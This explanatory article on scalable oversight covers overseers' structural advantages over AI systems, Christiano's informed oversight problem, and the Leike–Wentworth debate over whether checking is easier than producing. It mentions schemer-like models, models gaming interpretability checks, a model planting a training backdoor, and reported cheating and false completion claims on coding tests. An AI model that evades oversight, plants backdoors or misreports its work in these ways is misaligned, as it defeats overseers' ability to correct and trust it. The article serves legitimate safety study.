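# Structural advantages an overseer holds over the AI system it oversees

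## What an overseer's structural advantage is

In AI safety, an overseer is whoever judges an AI system's work and decides what happens to the system afterwards. It may be one person, a team, or a team with software tools. Chatbot developers already oversee their models at large scale. People or other models score the outputs, and the developer trains the model towards higher scores. This method becomes less reliable when the model is better at the task than the people scoring it. They will sometimes give high marks to work that is wrong, or that does harm they can't see, and training on those marks will produce more such work. Researchers call the search for solutions to this problem scalable oversight.

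One way to improve oversight is to make overseers better at the task. Another is to use their structural advantages, which are the things their position lets them do however good or bad they are at the task. Overseers can look inside the model, return it to an earlier state and run it again, question several copies of it separately, and decide how to train it. No employer can do these things to an employee. It is still unclear how much these abilities help an overseer who lacks the skill for the task.

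### The eight-year-old employer

Ajeya Cotra, in a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes an eight-year-old who inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult. The child must hire an adult to run the company, invest the money and make the decisions a parent would. Some applicants are "saints", who want to help. Some are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions, regardless of later consequences. The rest are "schemers", who want the company for themselves and will behave well until they have it.

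The child sees only how the applicants behave, and adults with very different motives can behave the same way. If the child asks each applicant for a five-year plan and picks the one that makes most sense, a sycophant with a ruinous plan can get the job, because an eight-year-old can't tell a good plan from one that sounds good. So can a schemer who doesn't intend to follow the plan. If the child instead picks the adult whose decisions are most like the child's own, an adult who really decides like an eight-year-old would ruin the company, and one who is only pretending might be a schemer. Giving each candidate a trial period and hiring whoever does best favours anyone who knows how to behave on probation.

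The child in Cotra's story is limited by her rules as well as by ignorance. The rules forbid résumés and reference checks, and allow only a trial or interview of the child's own design. Phoning a former employer takes no business sense, and it helps because the former employer saw things the child didn't and the person doing the hiring is in a position to ask. Without that help, the child has only an eight-year-old's judgement to rely on.

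In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky retells the story and gives the child back some of the help, without teaching the child anything about running a company. The child might be able to read minds, or to have the candidates evaluate and criticise one another and then check only some basic factual claims. The child might also be able to limit what the new hire knows or has authority over, and still end up with a company that works.

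That is the distinction between skill and position. A structural advantage is one that the overseer has because of access, the order of moves, or power over the system. A rough test is to put a less able person in the same chair and see whether the advantage is still there. A chemist who spots an impossible reaction in a model's proposed synthesis is using skill, and a less able replacement may miss it. The chemist's power to run the model again with one ingredient changed goes with the chair. (What the replacement can make of the second run is another matter.)

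People in different roles therefore hold different advantages over the same model. A customer who uses a model over the internet can usually ask it the same thing twice but can't inspect its internals or retrain it, while the developer can do all three.

### What the overseer has in hand

The systems at issue are neural networks. A language model converts text into numbers, then combines them with a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, over many rounds of arithmetic. Each round produces intermediate results, called activations, which feed into the next, and the final output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text. After training, the weights stay the same from one request to the next, while the activations depend on the input.

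Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand, starting from random values. In Cotra's description, developers give the model an example of the task, assign a numerical score (the reward) to what it does, and let an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent adjust the weights so that the score would have been a little higher. They repeat this millions or billions of times. Modern chatbots learn first by predicting huge amounts of text and get most of their reward-based training later, but both stages make small, repeated adjustments to the weights.

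Training produces a network that does the task well, but it doesn't explain how the network does it. Cotra illustrates this with a made-up category, the "thneeb". Suppose every thneeb in the training examples is red and has the same shape, and the network is then shown a red object of another shape and an object of the right shape in another colour. Most people would call the second object the thneeb, but a network would probably choose the red one. Both rules fit the training examples, so the developer can't tell from the training score which one the network learned. The child has the same difficulty telling a saint from a competent schemer.

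A trained network is a file, so its owner has powers that no employer has over an employee. The owner can copy it exactly. During a conversation, the network's state consists of the weights, the text so far, and any files or tools the developer has connected, so an owner who has saved all of these can return it to any earlier point. The owner can also record every activation as the network runs.

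The capability gap is how much better the overseen model is than its overseer at the tasks that matter. The gap varies by task, so a model may write better proofs than its overseer but be worse at guessing what the overseer's client wants. An overseer who is better at a task can check the model by redoing a sample of its work and comparing the results. Structural advantages matter most when the model is better, because redoing the work would then produce a worse answer than the one under review.

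Five of them come up again and again in the literature on oversight:

- **Checking.** The overseer judges an answer that the model had to find. Anyone who can multiply can confirm the factors of a large number, though finding them may be far beyond that person.
- **Reading internals.** The overseer examines the weights and activations, and also the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The hope is to find signs of a bad answer, or of a bad motive, that the answer itself doesn't show.
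- **Rerunning.** The overseer starts the model again from a saved state, with the input unchanged or altered in one respect, and compares the runs. A person remembers the previous interview. A restored model does not.
- **Questioning copies.** The overseer puts questions to several copies that can't communicate, or sets one to criticise another. A false story is harder to keep up when each copy must invent it alone.
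- **Controlling training.** The overseer picks the data and the reward, and so has a hand in what sort of model there is to oversee.

The last of these has no counterpart in the story of the child, because the applicants' characters are already formed when they arrive. Cotra herself uses the hiring process to represent training, a search through possible models for one that performs well.

### Pope's comparison with human employees

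The fullest early list of such advantages came from Quintin Pope of Oregon State University, who took part in *Debate series* (2023), an online exchange about whether to pause AI development. He sorted the ways of influencing another mind into prompting, training and direct intervention on its thinking, and argued that all three work better on an AI system than on a person.

Pope uses "prompting" broadly to mean any influence through what the other party sees and hears, including arguments, threats and offers of trade. A developer controls all of a model's input, whereas an employer controls only a small part of what an employee sees. The developer can also try many prompts separately, so that the response to one isn't affected by the others, while an employee remembers a clumsy first attempt. Developers can often use the model's internals to find the wording that will influence it most.

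The difference between overseeing an AI and overseeing a person is even larger in training. A developer sets the learning objective, selects the data, attaches a reward to each action and can then test the outcome in millions of situations. Parents and schools affect only a small part of what a child experiences, and nobody can state exactly what objective the child's brain is learning from. Developers can also intervene directly on the system. The closest an employer can come is giving an employee alcohol to make them more agreeable. Putting electrodes in the employee's reward centres would be a crime, but researchers routinely do the equivalent to neural networks.

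Pope added that all this is easier to study in models than in people. A researcher can restore a model to its original state after every experiment, so no experiment affects the next. Spending $50 million on a method that controls one person would make little sense, but spending it on a method that controls a model can make more sense because the method works on every copy of that model.

Pope mentions most of the five advantages but leaves out checking, presumably because employers have it as well. He treats copies as a saving, not as witnesses whose accounts can be used against one another. He was also making a different argument, that such controllable systems would concentrate power in their owners' hands, and he saw the advantages as a reason for worry as much as for comfort.

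Pope's evidence that control was working came from OpenAI's assistants up to GPT-4, each of which he judged better aligned than the one before. He also judged GPT-4 less capable than most people who could work remotely. So for most work the overseers were more capable than the model, and their success is little evidence of what happens when the model is more capable. These powers also come from control of the software rather than from the role of overseer, so a model that gained write access to its own weights could use several of them on itself.

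Having the file is also a long way from understanding it. Pope and Nora Belrose made a stronger case in a later essay, "AI is easy to control", and one response, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, granted that possession of the weights is a reason for hope but saw a "huge gap" between having them and knowing what goes on inside. (Another, Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, belongs to a longer dispute about what full access does for the person training a network.)

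### The informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had already described that gap more precisely. In his informed oversight problem, one agent acts and another, the overseer, rewards it. To reward good actions reliably, the overseer must know whatever the acting agent knows about how good its action is.

In one of his examples, we want a model to paint original pictures. A judge can't tell whether a picture is original just by looking at it, because the answer depends on which other pictures the model used to make it. The model's computation may contain that information. If the judge doesn't have it, a skilful copy earns the same reward as an original, and copying may well be easier.

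An entry in an online encyclopedia, Arbital's *Informed oversight*, puts the condition in formal terms. Write U(y) for the real value of an action y by the overseer's own standards, and R(y) for the reward the overseer gives. The difference between them is the overseer's error, e(y), so that

R(y) = U(y) + e(y).

Training pushes the model towards the action with the highest expected reward R, given everything the model has learned. If the model has no information about the error, the expected error is the same for every action. The action with the highest expected reward then also has the highest expected value, and the overseer gets what they wanted. Arbital describes this condition as the reward being an efficient estimate of the value relative to the model. If the model can predict which actions the overseer will overrate, training favours those actions.

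Here, the model knows a fact if the computation that selects its action uses that fact. This doesn't require conscious thought or an intention to deceive. It also doesn't require the model to be more capable than the overseer. Arbital assumes an overseer smarter than the agent and still gives formal cases, such as a partly completed Sudoku, in which the overseer can't tell what reward to give. The problem is worse when the model is more capable, because it then knows more that the overseer doesn't.

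Access doesn't solve this because an overseer can have the evidence and still fail to recognize it. Christiano's other example is a model that defends a computer network and gets a high reward whenever its owner concludes that no attack took place. Disabling the alarms would earn that reward as surely as stopping the attackers. The owner can log every bit that crosses the network and still miss an attack, because a harmless-looking string of bits can do a great deal of damage. Similarly, if the painter looked up other pictures in an external archive, the judge can read the archive's log, but if the pictures affected its weights during training, the judge has the evidence on disk and no way to find it.

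The obvious remedies all have drawbacks. An overseer could refuse every action whose rationale they don't understand, but many good actions work for reasons that are hard to discover, and a developer who gives those up will fall behind one who doesn't. It is also unclear what counts as understanding the rationale, since any real action has some consequences that nobody has traced. An overseer could ask the model for an explanation, but this tends to produce the case for the action when the overseer needs the case against it. Some of what a model knows also consists of regularities in its training data that are too complicated for a short explanation. The overseer could study the same data, but they might not find the same regularities.

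According to Christiano, the overseer needs the facts that the model has about its own action, but not a complete understanding of how the network works.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, by William Saunders, requires even less of the overseer. It proposes that the overseer find a way to detect forbidden actions with any probability above zero, and make the penalty inversely proportional to that probability. Suppose a forbidden action earns 1 when undetected, the overseer catches one in a thousand, and the penalty is 1,000. The expected reward is 0.999 − 1, or −0.001, so the action isn't worth taking. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wanted punishments to grow as they became less certain. However, a model that learns by trial and error would meet the penalty only about once in every thousand offences, and no penalty is large enough if the overseer can't detect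 the action at all. Still, the scheme shows how an advantage such as rerunning the model or inspecting its activations could be useful without closing the whole gap in knowledge, since it may raise the chance of detection above zero.

### Three questions to put to any advantage

Structural advantages differ in how much the overseer must understand to use them. If two separated copies give contradictory accounts of the same event, an overseer knows that something is wrong without knowing anything about the subject. A table of activations requires more understanding. Arbital considers letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts, but objects that the overseer would then need to understand something of the agent's mental architecture. Criticism between models falls somewhere in the middle. Karnofsky imagines one adult warning a child that another adult, who denies it, is lying, and he isn't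 sure the child could work out who is right. If an advantage requires a lot of understanding, the overseer again needs some of the skill it lacked.

Some advantages hold even if the model knows about them. A wrong factorisation, for example, is still wrong if the model knows that someone will multiply the factors together. Other advantages look more fragile. Copies of a model that expect to be questioned separately might settle on the same story because they reason alike. Karnofsky worries that an AI system might learn to manipulate its own "digital brain", so that overseers who shut down or retrain systems whose brains look suspicious end up selecting for brains that only look safe. He adds that this seems a good deal harder than just behaving deceptively.

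As a model improves, its developer can still copy and restart it, because it is still a file, but using this advantage may become harder or easier. Karnofsky allows that networks may become larger and harder to decode, or that better models may help with the decoding. In his worst case, very capable systems reason with concepts that people couldn't grasp in centuries of effort, and the old methods stop working without the overseer noticing. The overseer keeps getting reassuring results from a system that was once honest and now only appears to be.

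## Whether checking is easier than producing

Checking is the one advantage on the list that employers, editors and customers have too. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made it the basis of a plan for supervising very capable models in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). The argument runs as follows:

1. Many problems have answers that are easier to check than to find.
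2. The work people want from AI systems consists largely of such problems.
3. So an overseer who couldn't do the work can still tell good work from bad, reward the good and refuse the rest.

People on both sides of the argument use "easier" in three senses: that checking takes less time or computing than producing, that the overseer can reach a reliable verdict at all, or that the verdict stays reliable when the producer is optimising to pass. A buyer can look over a used car in ten minutes, far less time than it takes to build one, and still miss a cracked engine block. A mechanic might find the crack, unless the seller has hidden it well. Quick checking helps an overseer, but the verdicts must also be reliable and stay reliable during training, because training pushes a model towards whatever the overseer approves.

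### Factoring and NP

The clearest examples come from mathematics. Suppose you want two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,633. If you try dividing by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), you succeed on the twenty-fourth attempt, with 89. Checking the answer takes one multiplication: 89 × 97 = 8,633. For a six-hundred-digit product of two large primes, a computer can still do the multiplication in far less than a second, but no published method would let ordinary computers find the factors in a lifetime.

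Factoring is easy to check in every sense. Multiplying the proposed factors takes little computation and always shows whether they are right, and a dishonest producer can't make wrong factors pass. The check works just as well when the factors are easy to find. Someone who notices that 8,633 is 93² − 4² gets the factors in one step, as 93 − 4 and 93 + 4, and multiplying 89 by 97 still confirms them.

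Computer scientists describe such problems by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that someone can check in polynomial time. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker V such that

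the answer for input x is "yes" if and only if V(x, w) accepts for some short w,

where "short" means that the length of w grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of x. Take the question whether 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 92. The answer is yes, the certificate w is 89, and V does a single division.

Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker that can solve the problem itself does not need the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have answers that are quick to check but slow to find. This conjecture is the formal support for Leike's principle. He adds that, for the methods people have thought of, the principle also holds in practice in tasks such as proof search and checking circuits or graphs.

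However, a problem in NP is guaranteed to have a certificate only when the answer is "yes". For example, if some assignment of true and false to the variables of a long logical formula makes the whole formula true, anyone who finds that assignment can show it. If there is no such assignment, nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every such formula. Overseers often want to confirm that something is absent, such as a security hole in a program or a harmful step in a plan.

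### The program that halts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that the appeal to NP is close to circular, because NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. P ≠ NP would show only that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, which is a much weaker claim than the argument requires.

He also gave a problem for which checking is harder than producing. Writing a program that eventually halts is trivial, since one instruction that prints "hello" will do, but no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

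The standard proof starts by assuming that a procedure H can always tell correctly whether a program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and then loops forever if H answers yes and halts if H answers no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H answered, so H is wrong about D and no such procedure can exist.

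Comparing writing a program that halts with checking whether a program halts is slightly unfair to the checker, because the producer can choose which program to write, while the checker must handle every possible program. An overseer can see that a trivial one-line program halts. It is much harder to tell whether a program halts if it searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only when it finds one. Running that program would eventually confirm that it halts, if it does, but the wait could be arbitrarily long, and until it ended the overseer couldn't tell whether the program was slow or would run forever.

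Still, the example shows a real disadvantage for the overseer, which has to check whatever arrives, while the producer can stay with material it understands. This matters a great deal if the producer has a reason to send material that is hard to check, but little otherwise.

### Sending the work back

Paul Christiano replied that an overseer doesn't have to judge everything it receives. He compared the halting problem to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments and a precise definition of "tall" to decide whether it qualifies, but you could ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, an overseer who asked for a program that halts and received the one that searches for a contradiction can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts.

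This reply works if there is a good answer that the overseer can check and the producer can find with reasonable effort. Many useful programs, for example, contain only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, and a reader can confirm that these programs halt. Many websites also make checking easier by limiting what users can submit. It is hard to tell whether an arbitrary piece of HTML, the code behind web pages, is harmless, so these sites make users write in a restricted notation that leaves little room for harm.

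Checking can fail even when the overseer is smarter than the producer, because the producer may have information that the overseer can't recover. In Arbital's Sudoku case, the overseer wants the model's entries to belong to a correct solution of the whole puzzle. The model solved the puzzle first, so it has a solution that contains them. The overseer can find solutions too, but most of them differ from the model's entries, and that difference doesn't show that the entries are wrong.

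Another example uses a one-way function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 256 bits. Anyone can compute the string from the text, but no one knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. Suppose the overseer wants a string made from some text that begins with 111. The model can pick such a text and compute its string, which ensures that the answer is correct, but the overseer sees only 256 bits that look random. Being smarter wouldn't help the overseer much, because it doesn't know which text the model chose. In both examples, though, the overseer can refuse the answer until the model also supplies the full Sudoku grid or the original text, which makes the answer easy to check.

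The overseer has nothing like this when it needs to be sure that something is absent. Arbital's example is a picture of a cat that must not contain a hidden message, which someone could encode in tiny changes to the image. In a second example, which reverses the one above, the string must not come from any short text beginning with 111. A model that cheated could prove it by decoding the message or revealing the text, but as a comment on the page points out, there is no short proof that an answer is good. An overseer that rejects everything it can't check will therefore reject every picture of a cat, including those with no hidden message.

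Refusing can also sacrifice too much, even when it is possible. In an interview, Christiano gives the example of an AI system that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up whatever benefits such designs would have offered.

There is a statistical limit as well. Suppose that a fraction g of the model's answers are good, and that the overseer accepts a good answer with probability a and a bad one with probability b. If the attempts are independent, the share of good answers among those accepted is

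ga / (ga + (1 − g)b).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so trying again helps the overseer find an answer it accepts but doesn't make that answer more trustworthy. If 1% of the answers are good, and the overseer accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, it will accept something after about 17 attempts on average, and there is a 15% chance that what it accepts is good. If a much stricter overseer accepts only 10% of good answers and one bad answer in 10,000, it needs about 910 attempts, and what it accepts is good 91% of the time. Leike made the same point in an online discussion with Wentworth and Christiano, saying that an overseer can turn down good work, because more computing will produce more of it, but must not accept bad work. The reply to Wentworth therefore depends on the overseer recognising its own uncertainty, because asking again doesn't help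 when it feels sure that bad work is good.

### A bug that someone else has found

Some of the negative questions become easier if the overseer has help. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) describes a language model that writes an entire codebase. A person won't reliably find the subtle bugs in it. But suppose a second model points to a line and gives an input for which that line does something the programmer didn't intend. The person can work through the input to see whether the claim is right, which is much easier than finding the bug in the first place.

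In the language of NP, the line and the input together are a certificate that the code has a bug. The second model searches for them, and the human overseer only has to check them. Christiano used the same point against Wentworth. He granted that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but said it is usually quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. He asked for an example of a hole that takes a lot of time or expertise to recognise even after someone has explained it. He had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could see the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

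Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples if they existed, so it means little that nobody has produced one. Juries are notoriously unreliable, he added, which suggests that a lawyer can point out a real flaw in the other side's case and still not be understood. Christiano thought that software at least allows a better test, because someone who claims to have found a hole can go and attack the system. He also pointed out that researchers needn't look for flaws that are impossible to recognise. They can look for ones that take an hour, or ten, or a hundred, and see how the difficulty grows. That seems the more useful way to put the question. (Experiments with human reviewers, including reviewers who had a model's criticisms to help them, bear on it directly.)

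Even if every reported bug is easy to confirm, the overseer has no proof that all the bugs have been reported. It can fix bugs until the second model finds no more, but the code may still contain bugs that the model missed. Leike accepts this, and says that the code would count as something people can evaluate if the second model were perfect at finding bugs.

He pictures a series of levels. At level one, people can judge the work unaided. At level two, they need an assistant, but the assistant's own job is at level one, so people can train it reliably. Level three needs a level-two assistant, and so on. A report of a bug might come with a complicated test program, for instance, which could itself have bugs that another assistant has to look for. Leike's main worry is that the overseer may not know which level a task belongs to. A model with a better idea of this could recognise a task that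 is beyond its overseer's reach and do as it liked there. (Interactive proofs and debate between models take the idea further, by letting the overseer put follow-up questions to the producer.)

### Refrigerators, papers and safety research

Complexity theory can't settle whether the work people want from AI systems is easy to check, because that is an empirical question. Leike's evidence comes mostly from everyday life. Spectators who could never play professionally can tell who is winning, and sport would be dull if they couldn't. Shoppers can compare phones that they couldn't build. Companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working, and if those assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them would outperform the rest.

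Leike's one set of figures concerns NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, but NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees that chose at random would agree about 62% of the time. Reviewing therefore provides a real but noisy signal for about one-eightieth of the effort of writing. The committees may also have agreed on some wrong decisions. Leike claims only that it is easier to recognise a paper that will get into NeurIPS than to write one, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

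He also mentions nutritional supplements, whose quality customers can't judge. Supplements often contain less of the active ingredient than the label claims, or are contaminated, and finding out takes expensive laboratory equipment. As a result, the market is full of bad supplements.

Wentworth thinks most products are like supplements. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers the keyboard, water bottle, carpet and refrigerator in his house. He thinks that if he researched any of them thoroughly, he would usually find an avoidable flaw that mattered to him and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Because he hadn't noticed the flaw, it hadn't affected what he bought, and the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of a desk, chair and screen that put his neck at a slightly awkward angle. He didn't notice the angle,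 and when his neck later hurt, it took some investigation to find out why.

Wentworth expects the same to happen when people hand alignment research to AI systems, with the people checking what they know how to check and the work being bad in some other respect. He thinks Christiano believes the opposite, that checking is generally easy, and he traces much of their disagreement about AI to this difference, from how well large organisations work to how suddenly AI will improve.

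Christiano didn't take part in that discussion, but two other alignment researchers, Mark Xu and Rohin Shah, argued his side. Xu thought the post misdescribed Christiano, who is careful about hiring because he thinks it's hard to verify that someone is good at a job. Shah objected that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim, since checking can be easier than producing without being easy. A refrigerator may well have flaws that its owner never noticed, but they are a reason not to buy one only if the owner could more easily have built a better one.

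Shah is right about refrigerators, because a buyer is much better off with a flawed one than with none. But by "easier" he means that checking takes less effort, and an overseer of a dangerous system needs reliable verdicts. Wentworth answered that a single property that is both necessary for survival and hard to verify is enough to block outsourcing. His candidates include whether the system practises strategic deception, whether it builds another AI system, and whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" carry over to new situations as ours do. The hard property remains a problem even if the others are easy to check, because people can already delegate the easy ones.

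Xu didn't think one hard-to-check property settled the question. Strategic deception covers many kinds of behaviour, and an overseer who can detect some of them learns something about how often a training method produces deceptive systems. Developers could then change the training, or stop and study the problem. Partial checking is therefore useful as a warning, even where it can't certify that a system is safe. But the warning only helps if developers respond to it, and Xu thought the chance of finding every fatal flaw with current understanding was pretty low.

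Some of Wentworth's examples aren't hard problems in the mathematical sense. To ask whether choosing a refrigerator is in NP, he would have to write down a test that a refrigerator passes exactly when it is the best one for him by his own long-term values, and he has no idea how to do that. If an AI system gave him a formal proof that a certain model was best, he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. More computing power wouldn't help, because nobody has specified what to compute. In another example, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that gets a single launch. The product fails, and even then the worker who made the backup yellow connector can't tell whether that part was at fault.

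Alignment research contains problems of both sorts. Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* gives special attention to the fact that some parts of it seem easier to evaluate than others. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria of success on which experts agree, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and "fuzzy" if it lacks them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can fully define what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

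Any assessment of a new model's safety includes two tasks that can be hard to check. The first is judging how the model would behave when the stakes are real. Researchers can't give it the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty on a test, and must judge how well those predict its conduct. The second is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Imagine five tests, each of which misses a dangerous model one time in ten. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. But if they all depend on an assumption that fails one time in twenty, and they all miss the model when it fails, the chance that all five miss is at least one in twenty. A reviewer could confirm that each test was done properly, wrongly treat the tests as independent, and underestimate that chance by a factor of at least 5,000.

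Leike argues that alignment research must be easier to check than to produce, because otherwise a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it independently. That would be bad, but it doesn't show that checking is reliable. People who assess a colleague's proposal also rely on the colleague's honesty, since the colleague may have made mistakes but probably didn't choose the proposal because it would mislead them. One critic in the 2022 discussion feared that convincing others would be too easy, because people readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws.

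The same critic pointed to AES, a widely used encryption standard. By his rough guess, designing it took about a tenth of the effort cryptographers had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, and they still have no proof that AES is secure. Christiano answered that recognising a good cipher is plainly easier than inventing one. Both can be right if Christiano means the effort of one more check and the critic means the effort of learning how to check. People are still learning how to check alignment research.

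### Work that is optimised to pass

Unlike most of the producers discussed so far, a trained model is shaped by the check, because the developer uses the overseer's verdicts to train it. One objection raised in the discussion of Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* was that rewarding research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start to optimise for it.

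Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the overseer catches 90. Each caught error lowers the reward, so training makes errors of that kind rarer. The other ten don't lower the reward. After enough training, the model might make only one error of the kind the overseer catches and still make all ten of the kind the overseer misses. The overseer is as skilled as before, but now catches one error in eleven. The model has become more accurate, but the overseer's approval has become a much worse guide to the errors that are left. In the formula for sending work back, b was a fixed number, but training can raise it.

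Bowkis and colleagues expect this of automated alignment research even if no model intends to deceive anyone. They also expect errors that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. A model might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read the name. As evidence that models already produce misleading work, they cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These failures were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. It is harder to measure how often models do the same thing undetected on tasks that are difficult but possible.

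Wentworth argued that the odds are against the overseer from the start. Good ten-page alignment proposals are exponentially rarer than ones a human evaluator would accept as good, because they must also meet a complicated extra condition. Another participant illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. If 2^200 proposals look promising and 2^100 of them are correct, a promising proposal picked at random has a 2^−100 probability of being correct, which is effectively zero.

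Christiano replied that the same counting argument would apply to human researchers, so nearly all of their persuasive proposals would also be wrong, and that its conclusion does not depend on how good the evaluator is. He took this as a sign that the argument leaves out whatever matters. Wentworth answered that people who write a proposal can examine their own reasoning, which gives them grounds for trust besides the finished text. An AI system might reason so differently from people that faking a line of thought they can follow would be easier for it than actually reasoning that way.

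Neither people nor models pick proposals at random, so the count doesn't give the chance that a particular proposal is right. It does show how much an evaluator has to rely on something other than the proposal's appearance, such as the author's honesty or a check on how the author reached it. Christiano agreed that fooling an evaluator is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. He expected this to reverse quickly with longer evaluations and critics as well informed as the author. Wentworth doubted that it would, and much of their disagreement is about that forecast.

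A producer that means to deceive is even harder to check, as Leike says in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Go programs that play far better than any human lose to simple tricks, so great skill at judging ordinary positions doesn't guarantee the same skill with positions an opponent has designed to mislead. His example from alignment research is a malicious model that writes the code for training its successor. By controlling only the random numbers used in training, the model can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal triggers. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will find nothing wrong with the code.

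Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish prompts that elicit harmful answers from innocent ones. The proof relies on a standard type of cryptographic assumption.

An overseer who suspects malice also loses one of the best ways to check code, which is to run it, because someone must first read any code that might break out of its test environment. Leike cites Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result by showing that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. He concedes that rewriting the program from scratch may then take less work than finding a deliberately hidden flaw. Only an overseer capable of writing the program has that option.

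## How well people check AI work in practice

The reliability of a check depends largely on how much of it a machine can do. A computer can confirm every step of a formal proof. It can also run a program against a set of tests, although the tests won't cover everything the program might do. A research report contains nothing for a computer to run, so a person has to read it and decide whether to believe it. In 2026, people had a great deal of AI work of all three kinds to check.

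### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a statement in it, then a proof detailed enough for a computer to follow. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. The proof is a certificate in the sense used for NP, and the kernel is the checker V. The check is the same whether the author is a student or a model better at mathematics than anyone alive, and a persuasive style doesn't affect the result.

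On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed full or partial solutions to open problems. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. It had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

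OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traced the error to an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, with changes that ranged from repaired proofs to an updated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Within about two days, it had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722, or 2.4%. That figure is weak evidence of how many errors remain, because two days isn't long enough for anyone to read most of the rest.

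Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the results without a Lean proof, which were the majority. He wanted OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve. This would help checkers, because how far to trust an unverified proof depends partly on how often the model gets such problems right.

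Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had come close to doing that in August with a much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its staff helped formalise those proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. In October, OpenAI left much of the checking to whoever chose to read the papers.

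### What the proof is a proof of

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement from particular assumptions. Someone still has to decide whether that statement matches what its author meant. Fermat's last theorem, for instance, states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If an author leaves out the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ disproves the statement, and Lean will rightly accept the disproof. The opposite mistake makes a statement too easy to prove. For example, any claim about all even primes greater than 2 is true, because there aren't any. The impossible condition is easy to spot in that example, but it can be much harder to spot in a long formal definition.

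This still saves the overseer a lot of work, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and reading it takes less skill than following the proof. But it does take some skill, and two other announcements by OpenAI in 2026 show how formal code can fail to match ordinary mathematics.

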